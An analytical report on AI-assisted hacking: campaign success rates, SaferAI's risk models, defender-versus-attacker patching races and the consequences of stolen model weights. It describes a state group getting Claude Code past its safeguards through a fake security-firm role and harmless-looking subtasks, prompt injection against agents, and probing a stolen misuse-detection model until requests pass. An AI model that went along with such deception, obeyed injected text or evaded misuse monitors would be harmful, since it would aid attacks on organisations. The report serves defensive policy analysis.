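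Where victims had such basics in place, ARTEX could fail completely. In October, Microsoft watched it attack 327 business email accounts, making as many as 2,900 login attempts in a minute and more than 111,000 in a day. Microsoft saw no successful logins, according to an ABC News story carried by WOKV. That many attempts also make an attack easier for defenders to notice.

The number of ARTEX users who are beginners is unknown. Adam Meyers, who heads the attacker-tracking team at the security company CrowdStrike, told ABC News that users ranged from states to individuals who did not understand what they were doing. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* names several state-backed groups, including Salt Typhoon, which had previously broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. So the FBI's phrase about minimal expertise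 describes what the tool makes possible, and not every ARTEX attack is the work of an amateur. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) lists technology and semiconductor companies among the targets.

### How difficult were the break-ins?

Most of the attempts failed. The table lists the campaigns with published counts of both targets and successes.

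| Campaign and source | Targets | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, 10–15 September (Sela) | 105 attack projects | At least 27 companies | At least 26% |
| Mostly online shops, from 25 September (NDTV) | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 | About 8% |
| Suspected Chinese intelligence gathering with Cairn (Help Net Security) | At least 19 organisations | 10 | About 50% |
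| Customers of the software supplier ConnectWise, attacked with ARTEX by a China-aligned group (iAfrica) | More than 2,250 | At least 162 | About 7% |
| Targets of the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda, attacked with ARTEX (iAfrica) | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4% |
| Password theft by a French speaker with moderate skills (Cisco Talos) | List of 9,180 machines | 54 | 0.6% |

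The rates are not strictly comparable, because the investigators counted different things as a success, from taking over a website to reading a few files. The operator with the highest rate picked a small number of targets and tried some of them again with a stronger model, while the one with the lowest rate worked through a list of machines that merely looked vulnerable. Even 26 percent would overestimate an attacker's chance against one particular company if that company defends itself better than the average online shop.

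Meyers told ABC News that there's "nothing new under the sun here". He said the tools do what human hackers did, only faster and against more targets, and that defenders know how to stop it. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian blames a "vulnerability debt", meaning flaws that organisations have known about for years and not fixed. Unit 42 similarly concluded that AI had increased the number and scope of attacks in the Cairn operations it studied, but not their complexity.

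Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, was more struck by what he saw. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel that was open to the internet and noticed a subtle flaw in it. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server run their commands. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said, using a common insult for people who run others' hacking tools without understanding them. The evidence for the last step is the agents' own report, and this was one case out of more than 100.

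Meyers is talking about the kinds of flaw, which were all familiar, while Fagerland is talking about the search that led to one. Even a familiar kind of flaw can be hard to find in a forgotten system, and finding it used to take a patient, experienced person who thought the company was worth the effort. The operator in Fagerland's case supplied fewer than 100 characters of instructions. If the agents' report is accurate, they did something that most beginners could not have done themselves, even though the type of flaw was not new.

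An "old" flaw may have been fixed only days earlier. On 27 August 2026, PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, released emergency fixes for flaws that attackers were already using. SC Media reports that on 31 August somebody began using AI to develop attacks on these flaws, went from an empty workspace to a working attack on real systems in under four hours, and deployed hundreds of agents. A blog post, The CyberSec Guru's *The AI swarm that breached 440 PaperCut servers worldwide*, gives the number of breached servers as 440. Even a business that installed every update within two weeks could have been breached.

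## Do weak attackers gain more from AI than strong ones?

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices more than technical participants on the easiest attack chain, though the trial was too small to be sure of the difference. A larger trial would not settle the question by itself, because "gaining more" has at least three meanings. A group of attackers can gain the most relative to its own starting point. It can gain the most in absolute reach, meaning the added chance of success and the targets that come within range. Or its gain can add the most to the harm that all attackers do together. A different group may come out ahead each time, as in this example with invented numbers:

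| | Beginners | Professional gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 1% | 40% |
| Chance with AI | 10% | 70% |
| Relative gain | 10 times | 1.75 times |
| Absolute gain | 9 points | 30 points |
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 100 |
| Extra break-ins per year | 900 | 30 |
| Harm per break-in | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra harm per year | $9 million | $15 million |

The beginners gain far more relative to where they started, and they cause nearly all of the extra break-ins. The gangs gain more per attempt and add more total harm. If there were twice as many beginners, they would add $18 million in harm, which is more than the gangs add.

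People often describe AI as skill-levelling, meaning that it narrows the gap between beginners and experts by helping beginners more. Whether the gap narrows also depends on the measure. In the table, the ratio of the gangs' chance of success to the beginners' falls from 40 to 7, but the difference grows from 39 percentage points to 60.

### SaferAI's risk models

Few published models explain how AI's hacking ability might turn into harm, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers a single kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, covers nine. Each model pairs one of RAND's classes of attacker with a type of target and a method of attack, and estimates the yearly harm as

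number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

One of the nine covers ransomware gangs of about ten people (OC3) that exploit flaws in internet-facing software to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs steal the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand money. The study first estimates the harm without AI.

The study starts from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. It assumes that 200 of them are OC3 gangs, that 40 percent of those target companies of this size, that 40 percent of that group both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs. The study makes three rough estimates of the number of attempts per year, getting 150 from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang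 would need. It uses 200.

The chance of success comes from multiplying the chances of nine steps, each estimated on the assumption that the step before it worked. They range from 50 percent for getting malicious code to run to 90 percent for collecting the data, and the product is 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom on average, since only about 30 percent pay. The whole sum is

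10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate how AI would change these numbers, SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, according to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

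SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so they worked only on that model. For the other eight models, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

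The simulated experts also did the ransomware model. These are their most likely values for the numbers that SaferAI asked them to re-estimate, apart from those concerning the ransom:

| | Without AI | With the AI of 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
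| Gaining more permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

None of these changes is dramatic, but their effects multiply. If the four remaining steps stay as they were, the chance of success rises from 6.4 percent to about 10 and then 13 percent, and the number of successful attacks rises from 128 a year to roughly 270 and then 590. These figures come from multiplying the most likely values. The study instead drew values at random from the full range of each estimate, many thousands of times, because multiplying the most likely values of several uncertain numbers does not generally give the most likely total.

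The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their estimates of the chance of each step succeeding differed by less than 6 percent on average. They disagreed mostly about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower.

### Results by class

With 2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. The largest relative increase was for OC1 amateurs who trick companies into paying invoices to the wrong account. The simulated experts reasoned that AI already helped with collecting information about a victim and writing personal messages. This is a judgement about what AI could do, and it fits poorly with the lack of any visible surge in phishing in the year after ChatGPT's release.

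For OC2 attackers who buy stolen passwords and then steal data, AI increased the number of attacks without making each one more likely to succeed. In the OC3 models, more gangs attacked small companies and succeeded much more often, while attacks on large companies hardly grew in number and expected harm there was slightly lower than without AI. The simulated experts thought that 2025's AI could not meaningfully help OC4 teams with the sophisticated exploits they would need against a large electricity network. For OC5 espionage, all four factors in the formula went down. The explanation was that an unreliable tool might mislead people who were already skilled.

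The results at the two ends of the scale look like skill-levelling, but SaferAI found no uniform pattern in between and no strong correlation between an attacker's class and the size of the uplift. There are also good reasons to distrust the results at the two ends.

The attacker classes differ in both their targets and their methods. The amateurs write emails, which language models do very well, while the OC5 agency steals missile designs with malware that rewrites itself. If AI helps the amateurs more, that may be because they are amateurs or because they write emails. To separate these explanations, SaferAI would have needed to compare several classes attempting the same attack on the same target, but none of its models includes this comparison.

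The decline for OC5 is partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, and this lowers an average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the study calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the original estimate for some quantity is 10, with a range from 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and also answers 10, but gives a range from 5 to 20, the average drops to about 10.8. The model would then show AI cutting the quantity by more than half, only because the expert gave a narrower range.

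SaferAI also left out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible for estimating harm from known kinds of attack, but it excludes the change that matters most for AI developers, which is weak attackers becoming able to attack targets they couldn't before. Without AI, the number of such attacks is close to zero, so a relative gain means very little. SaferAI acknowledges that covering these cases would need a different sort of model.

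A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the method, guessed that experts would do better if asked directly about the yearly harm, which would avoid multiplying ten uncertain numbers together. But a single total would hide the reasons for a disagreement, which are arguably the most useful thing the nine human experts produced.

Several people argued that AI would help the weaker OC3 gangs and do little for the stronger ones. Others replied that this might not add much harm, because a few groups account for most of the activity. For example, eight sellers of access to hacked companies make 80 percent of the offers, and ransomware suppliers give the better-defended targets to their better partners. Some also doubted that many newcomers would appear, since joining an established ransomware operation takes reputation and money; LockBit asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.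 If these objections are right, weak attackers could gain the most relative to their starting point and still add little to the total harm.

### Which setting fits late 2026?

The study's "current" setting is already out of date. SaferAI based it on two sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of the tasks it attempted, and BountyBench, where the best known system had found 12.5 percent of the flaws. The hardest Cybench task that SaferAI assumed AI could do in this setting took the fastest human team 43 minutes. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had finished a simulated attack that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

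The other setting, in which AI reliably solves every task in both sets, is probably closer to the models of late 2026. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in April were near their maximum scores, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's warning that evaluations intended to be hard for years "are saturated in months". Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that high scores make real-world risk harder to judge, because a model that solves every task may be just capable enough to do so or far more capable than the tasks require. The newest models could therefore cause more harm than even SaferAI's higher setting implies.

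The case for skill-levelling is weaker at the higher setting. The simulated experts thought AI at that level could probably develop the exploits an OC4 team needs, and the argument about friction depended on the tool often getting things wrong. Most of the reasons for expecting strong attackers to gain little were based on the weaknesses of 2025's models. Amateurs would gain more too, and they and the OC2 data thieves still showed the largest growth in the number of attacks. But the human experts became less certain about the number of attackers and the harm per attack as the AI they had to imagine became more capable.

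### The case for strong attackers

The answer depends largely on whether AI gives everybody the same skill or multiplies what they already have. If an agent could do whatever an average professional can, a beginner would rise to that level, and a professional would gain little except time. If AI instead let each person do five times as much, a lone hacker would gain the equivalent of 4 more people, and a state unit of 100 would gain the equivalent of 400. The two gains would be equal in relative terms, but the state's would be a hundred times larger in absolute terms. RAND's test of Claude Code on its own looked more like the first case, and the hackers' logs that Talos collected looked more like the second.

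The best-documented example of a strong attacker using an AI agent is a campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

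The group's members chose the targets and built a system that let Claude work with little supervision. They told Claude it worked for a security company and gave it the attack in small, harmless-looking pieces. Claude then surveyed the targets, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. If staff time were the only limit, a group that did only 10 to 20 percent of the work could run five to ten times as many campaigns with the same people.

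The group's own skill still mattered, because Claude sometimes made up passwords or reported public information as secret. Anyone can find out that a password is made up by trying it, but recognising that a supposed secret is public takes someone who knows the subject. An intelligence agency employs such people and already knows which secrets it wants. It can also use those secrets itself, whereas a beginner has to find a way to turn stolen files into money.

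Anthropic also warns that less experienced and less well-resourced groups may now be able to carry out attacks like this. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because a state-sponsored group built the system behind it. The two campaigns run with Cairn a year later are better evidence, at least for attacks on online shops, because their operators could download a comparable system for free. Free tools like these gave weak attackers something that only a skilled team could have built in 2025, but they were also available to stronger attackers, and state-backed groups were using some of them, such as ARTEX.

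The broadest evidence on real attackers with different levels of skill comes from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year studied to 56 percent in the second. More attackers with low or middling skill were using Claude inside victims' networks instead of only to prepare attacks, although better detection may explain some of the rise.

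The correlation between an attacker's skill and the rest of their risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This fits the idea that AI makes skill matter less, but it does not show that beginners gained more, because the score does not measure the difference between what the same person could do with and without AI. Claude also graded each person's skill from their prompts, and errors in those grades would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

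The Chinese state-sponsored group scored highest, with the full 100 points. It used Claude for 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used it for about as many. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the way it connected these techniques so that Claude could carry out most of an intrusion on its own. A person still directed the final transfer of the stolen data. A careful agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would not appear in the sample.

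### How far the evidence supports skill-levelling

The evidence that weak attackers gain relatively more from AI than strong ones is strongest for fairly easy attacks. In controlled tests, novices tended to gain more than skilled people, and an agent can now do the kind of exercises used in those tests with almost no help from its user. For harder attacks, neither of RAND's studies allows a good comparison.

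Absolute gains are harder to compare because nobody has measured what AI adds for the strongest attackers. SaferAI points out that a realistic trial of top state hackers attacking espionage targets is impossible, so estimates of their gains depend on cases such as the 2025 campaign and on expert judgement. The judgement that strong attackers gain more in absolute terms seems more likely to be right for difficult, well-chosen targets, where planning and checking matter most. Across large numbers of poorly defended companies, AI may well lead to more extra break-ins by weak attackers than by strong ones, because there are so many more weak attackers.

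The claim about harm rests almost entirely on estimates, and outside the ransomware model, nearly all the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Which group adds the most harm depends heavily on the number of attackers, which is among the quantities the simulated and human experts disagreed on most.

An AI developer can plan its defences without knowing whether weak attackers gain more from AI than strong ones. Nevo's warning about less-resourced attackers would be correct if AI gave them a realistic chance of reaching valuable systems, even if states gained more. If states do gain more, the developer has a second reason to improve its security.

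## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Better-equipped attackers are a problem for an AI developer only if its defences fail to keep up. Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws, sort through alarms and write repairs. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, judged that AI tended to help defenders slightly more than attackers, but that this might not last. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, holds that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

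Withers and Rescorla are partly writing about different work. Withers relies heavily on AI's ability to watch large networks and respond to attacks in real time, while Rescorla is mainly concerned with flaws in software that people already use. Such software is hard to make safe quickly, even with a model that finds flaws in hours.

### What each side has to do

An attacker who finds a flaw has to turn it into a working attack and find one machine that still has the flaw. A defender who finds the same flaw has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. Several organisations usually share the defensive work, because most companies run software that somebody else wrote.

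Defenders have advantages too. A company can read its private code, which outsiders normally can't, and search it for flaws before release. It also decides how to lay out its network, what activity to record and who may log in. Withers adds that defenders can pool what they learn about attacks, while attackers have to work in secret.

Searching first helps defenders more when both sides' tools find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and a model finds 90 percent of them. The defender repairs those 45, leaving 5. If the attacker's copy of the model misses the same 5, the attacker finds nothing, but if it has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, it will almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 percent).

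Rescorla notes that maintainers of open-source programs already receive reports of the same flaw from different researchers using language models, which is some evidence that the tools find many of the same flaws. This overlap is bad for defenders until they install the repair, because attackers will probably find the flaw too, but it is good for them afterwards. A stronger model also finds flaws that a weaker one missed. Mozilla found 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Holley, whom Rescorla cites on the Firefox work, argues that flaws are finite and defenders will eventually remove them all. Withers thinks the flaws in complex software are effectively inexhaustible, at least as people write it now. The Firefox result doesn't settle this, but it does mean that defenders have to search again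 with each better model.

Withers also worries about the cost of running the best models. The attacker in Sela's retail campaign paid about $25 a scan. At that price, a company with 2,000 systems would pay $50,000 to scan each once, while an attacker who picked 20 would pay $500. Withers expects this to matter most against well-funded attackers. Attackers with less money will more often use older or cheaper models. By his figures, the price of a given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so most companies with a security budget could afford the same scans.

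Unreliable tools handicap defenders for longer than attackers. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, most of the harm falls on the victim. But a defender's agent that crashes a server causes the damage it was meant to prevent, so companies will want a person to approve their agents' changes, which takes time.

### The race to repair

For a flaw that only the newest models can find, the defender stays ahead if

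time to find + time to repair + time to install < time until attackers have equal tools

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at building exploits about 17 weeks later, in August. If the lag were eight months, the upper end of the usual range, attackers would need about 35 weeks. The table assumes that the software's maker takes four weeks to find a flaw. Two rows allow two weeks for the repair, the average that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The third row allows 13 weeks, close to the 90 days that finders conventionally wait before publishing a flaw.

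| Organisation | Find + repair + install (weeks) | Attackers catch up in 17 weeks | Attackers catch up in 35 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs repairs in two weeks | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 9 weeks to spare | 27 weeks to spare |
| Installs repairs after a year | 4 + 2 + 52 = 58 | Exposed for 41 weeks | Exposed for 23 weeks |
| Installs in two weeks, but has a slow supplier | 4 + 13 + 2 = 19 | Exposed for 2 weeks | 16 weeks to spare |

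The slow organisation loses in both cases, even if the head start is doubled. The quick one wins comfortably unless its supplier is slow. Anthropic's two-week average probably understates how long repairs take, because it presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

These calculations apply to a flaw that stays secret until attackers have a model good enough to find it. Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw sooner, and an attacker who can read the fix may not need a Mythos-class model. In the PaperCut case, somebody using AI had a working attack in under four hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) repeats reports that the newest models cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks on them from months to hours.

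If an attack takes one day to build after a security update comes out, even an organisation that installs the update in two weeks is exposed for 13 days, and one that waits a year is exposed for 364. Most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cited had no policy of installing updates within two weeks, so they may be exposed for longer than 13 days.

New models make slow installation even worse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after Mythos Preview. An organisation that takes a year to install repairs would not yet have fixed the flaws found with Mythos when defenders and attackers started searching with a better model.

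### What early access achieved

In May, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos Preview, had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla had fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws. Businesses using Anthropic's publicly available scanning tool with a less capable model, Opus 4.7, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

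These organisations were all repairing their own code. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it could report flaws but usually had to wait for volunteers to fix them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer totals in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
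|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Remaining reports | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled. Over those 23 weeks, an average of about 150 flaws were reported and about 23 repaired each week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

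That estimate is probably too pessimistic about the reports themselves. Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals, so the two columns are not fully comparable. But the table doesn't show how many users have installed the 629 repairs. It also leaves out most of what the models found, because people have to check the findings first. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws.

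Maintainers are also short of time. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) quotes an NCSC director who said that AI was finding flaws in the British government's own systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of a government trial of frontier models for defence, warns that the work of choosing, reviewing and writing repairs must not overwhelm the people doing it.

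Critics doubt some of Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been repaired and that the company was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose waiting period is over. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked them about five months into the programme and found that the company claimed 421 repairs in one place but listed only 202 in another. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

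The outside firms, however, confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed. The two results are compatible because the firms count a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Anthropic's count of serious flaws is therefore probably too high, but the shortage of repairs doesn't depend on how Claude rates the flaws.

The four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 thus helped organisations that could repair their own code, but helped open-source software much less. Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had fixed only 421 of 26,153 possible flaws by late August.

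### Shortening the delay

In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC had already judged that the most significant development in AI hacking would very probably be help with finding and exploiting flaws. On 1 May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. According to Computer Weekly, he predicted a "forced correction" for products whose makers had put off dealing with old weaknesses.

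According to SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* (2026), his advice includes automatic updates, a policy of updating by default, and hot patching, which repairs a program without restarting it. These measures shorten the installation time, the largest number in the table for the slow organisation. They also require more trust in suppliers, because an automatic update installs a faulty or malicious change as quickly as a good one.

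Some of the attacks described earlier relied on weak passwords or control panels left open to the internet, and no update would have stopped them. Anthropic therefore recommends requiring a second proof of identity, using safer default settings and keeping full records of activity. These measures also help against flaws that nobody has found yet, and they don't require the best AI model.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that defenders should get advanced hacking abilities first. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so he speaks for companies that sell the tools he recommends. He also says that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are especially exposed, because automation makes them worth attacking. Early access to a model would help a small water company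 only if someone there or at a supplier had time to act on the results.

In the longer run, AI could favour defenders by stopping flaws before software is released. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, thinks the effect could be positive if suppliers use the tools. Rescorla suggests having AI rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which used to cost too much. He is unsure whether the results would be safer, because people can't easily review so much new code. Rescorla also thinks attackers are ahead now, which is compatible with Horne's hope. But an organisation that installs updates once a year would be slow to benefit even from better software.

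### Are AI developers a special case?

An AI developer has its newest model before anyone outside the company. It employs people who know how to use the model and can repair the company's own code without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. It should therefore be more likely than most organisations to fix flaws in its own code before attackers exploit them.

Anthropic has less control over code that others wrote than over its own. It says that the open-source projects it searched support much of its infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any new open-source package it adopts. If it finds a flaw, its engineers could repair their own copy or stop using the package without waiting for the maintainers to publish a fix. They don't have the code for most commercial software and online services, so they have to wait for the supplier to fix flaws, like any other customer.

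The search also gives a thief another reason to break in. Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret until the waiting period ends. Anyone who stole those details would have a list of weaknesses in widely used software without needing a strong model to find them.

When code changes quickly, an earlier search for flaws can lose its value. Rescorla describes how Bun, a programming tool that Anthropic had acquired, moved to the programming language Rust in less than two weeks with the help of Anthropic's Fable model. Rust may well have made Bun safer, but a company that changes its software this quickly has to search it again just as quickly. If it uses the same model to write and check the code, the model may overlook its own mistakes.

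Heavy use of agents adds a weakness that no update can fully remove. An agent that reads text from outsiders may follow instructions hidden in it, and Rescorla says nobody knows how to prevent this completely. He recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Meserole warns particularly about an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted material and communicate with the outside world. For riskier uses, he suggests giving no single agent all three abilities, though this restriction makes agents less useful.

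A coding agent at an AI company could easily have all three if it works on private code, looks up documentation online and can send data out. An attacker might be able to exploit it just by getting it to read misleading text, and the developer's lead in finding software flaws would help little against that.

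## Why would theft or sabotage of AI systems by a minor attacker matter?

A lone hacker who stole a frontier model could do less with it than a government could. China, for example, has large data centres to run the model and researchers who could build on it. In letters of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, distinguished theft by a non-state actor from theft by China. The two thieves would probably act differently. A government has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, while someone who can't run the model has more reason to sell or publish it. Publication would make it available to every government and criminal group at once.

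The damage also depends on which asset the attacker reaches, and on whether they copy it, secretly change it or destroy it.

| Asset | Theft | Secret alteration | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model without the owner's monitoring | Hidden behaviour that the owner passes on to customers | Little harm if other copies exist |
| Algorithmic insights | Help with building or improving other models | False results that mislead the researchers | Little harm, because the researchers still know them |
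| Training data and code | Part of the recipe for a model, and a chance to look for flaws in the code | Faults or hidden behaviour in later models | Lost work and delay |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | A way to the other assets, or free use of paid services | An account that stays open to the attacker | Staff locked out for a while |
| Data centres | Free computing time, or access to the models running there | Errors in training, or a way back in | Lost computing until repairs are finished |

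### What a thief can do with weights

Weights are the most directly useful thing to steal. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, whoever has them can run the model and retrain it for a new purpose without doing any research. Like someone using an open-weight model, the thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. The trade publication SecurityWeek adds that a thief can copy weights without altering the original, so the theft may go unnoticed.

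The main obstacle is hardware. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and that a rented data-centre chip has 140 gigabytes of memory and costs $3 an hour. The thief would need at least 15 chips, and probably 16 because chips usually come in servers of eight, which would cost $48 an hour. RAND's budget of $1,000 for an amateur would last about 21 hours, its $10,000 for a lone professional nearly nine days, and its $1 million for a criminal syndicate more than two years. On these assumptions, hardware costs would limit an amateur to a short burst of use but would hardly limit a criminal group. Even a short burst could be enough for one serious attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to complete AISI's hardest range.

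The thief also needs software that fits the model's design, which the developer may never have published. A coding agent could help write it, but every hour of trial and error on the rented chips would cost another $48. Renting would also leave records, unless the thief used a stolen account.

Small models don't need such hardware. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud, which a thief could study to learn how to avoid detection. AI developers that use smaller models to spot misuse of their products could have the same problem. An attacker with a copy of such a model could test requests in private until one got past it.

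A thief who lacks the hardware to run a stolen model could sell the weights to someone who has it. The most likely buyers are governments and companies that already have enough chips, so a theft by a minor attacker could end up strengthening a major one. But the sale would be difficult. The buyer would want proof that the weights were real, and couldn't be sure that the seller wouldn't sell them again to somebody else. The seller would worry that the buyer was an undercover police officer. With no established market for stolen models, a thief might struggle to get anything close to what the weights cost to produce.

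Publishing stolen weights is much easier than running or selling them, because the thief needs neither chips nor a buyer. Nobody could recall the model afterwards. It would still be harder to use than an ordinary open-weight model, since reputable hosting companies would presumably refuse to offer it. People without their own hardware would have to rent chips and run the model themselves, or find a less careful host. That would deter many casual users, but not an organised group.

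How much publishing a stolen model would add depends on what people could already download. The security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected the hacking abilities of models such as Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, according to a joint statement reported in CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. If open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a stolen model gives its users a lead of about that long. The lead would be longer if the thief took an unreleased model, or one with an ability that open developers could not easily match.

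### Secrets that are small enough to carry away

Algorithmic insights are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which means it fell by roughly two-thirds each year. If a rival stole a year's worth of such improvements, a training run that would have cost it $300 million might cost $100 million. A small criminal group still could not afford the run.

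These insights are also harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a thief may be able to get a training method from code, documents or anyone who worked on it. The risk grows with the number of staff who need to know the method, and outsiders can infer some methods from how the finished model behaves. Large engineering systems are harder to steal, but the most valuable ideas aren't always large. Experts consulted for the RAND study said that something as important as the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Protecting the insights also requires protecting the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

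For a minor attacker, the most useful insights to steal are probably those that developers apply after the expensive part of training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some of these are cheap and simple enough for a small team, or even one person, to use on a publicly available model. A hacker who stole such a technique could improve an open-weight model without stealing any weights or renting a large data centre. The advantage would last until others discovered the same technique, which might take weeks or years.

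A thief can also search stolen private code for flaws. Nevo says that the code at leading AI companies can run to billions of lines, so there would be a lot to search. Credentials are useful mainly for getting access to everything else. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's 2024 study, lists them as one of nine categories of attack on weights.

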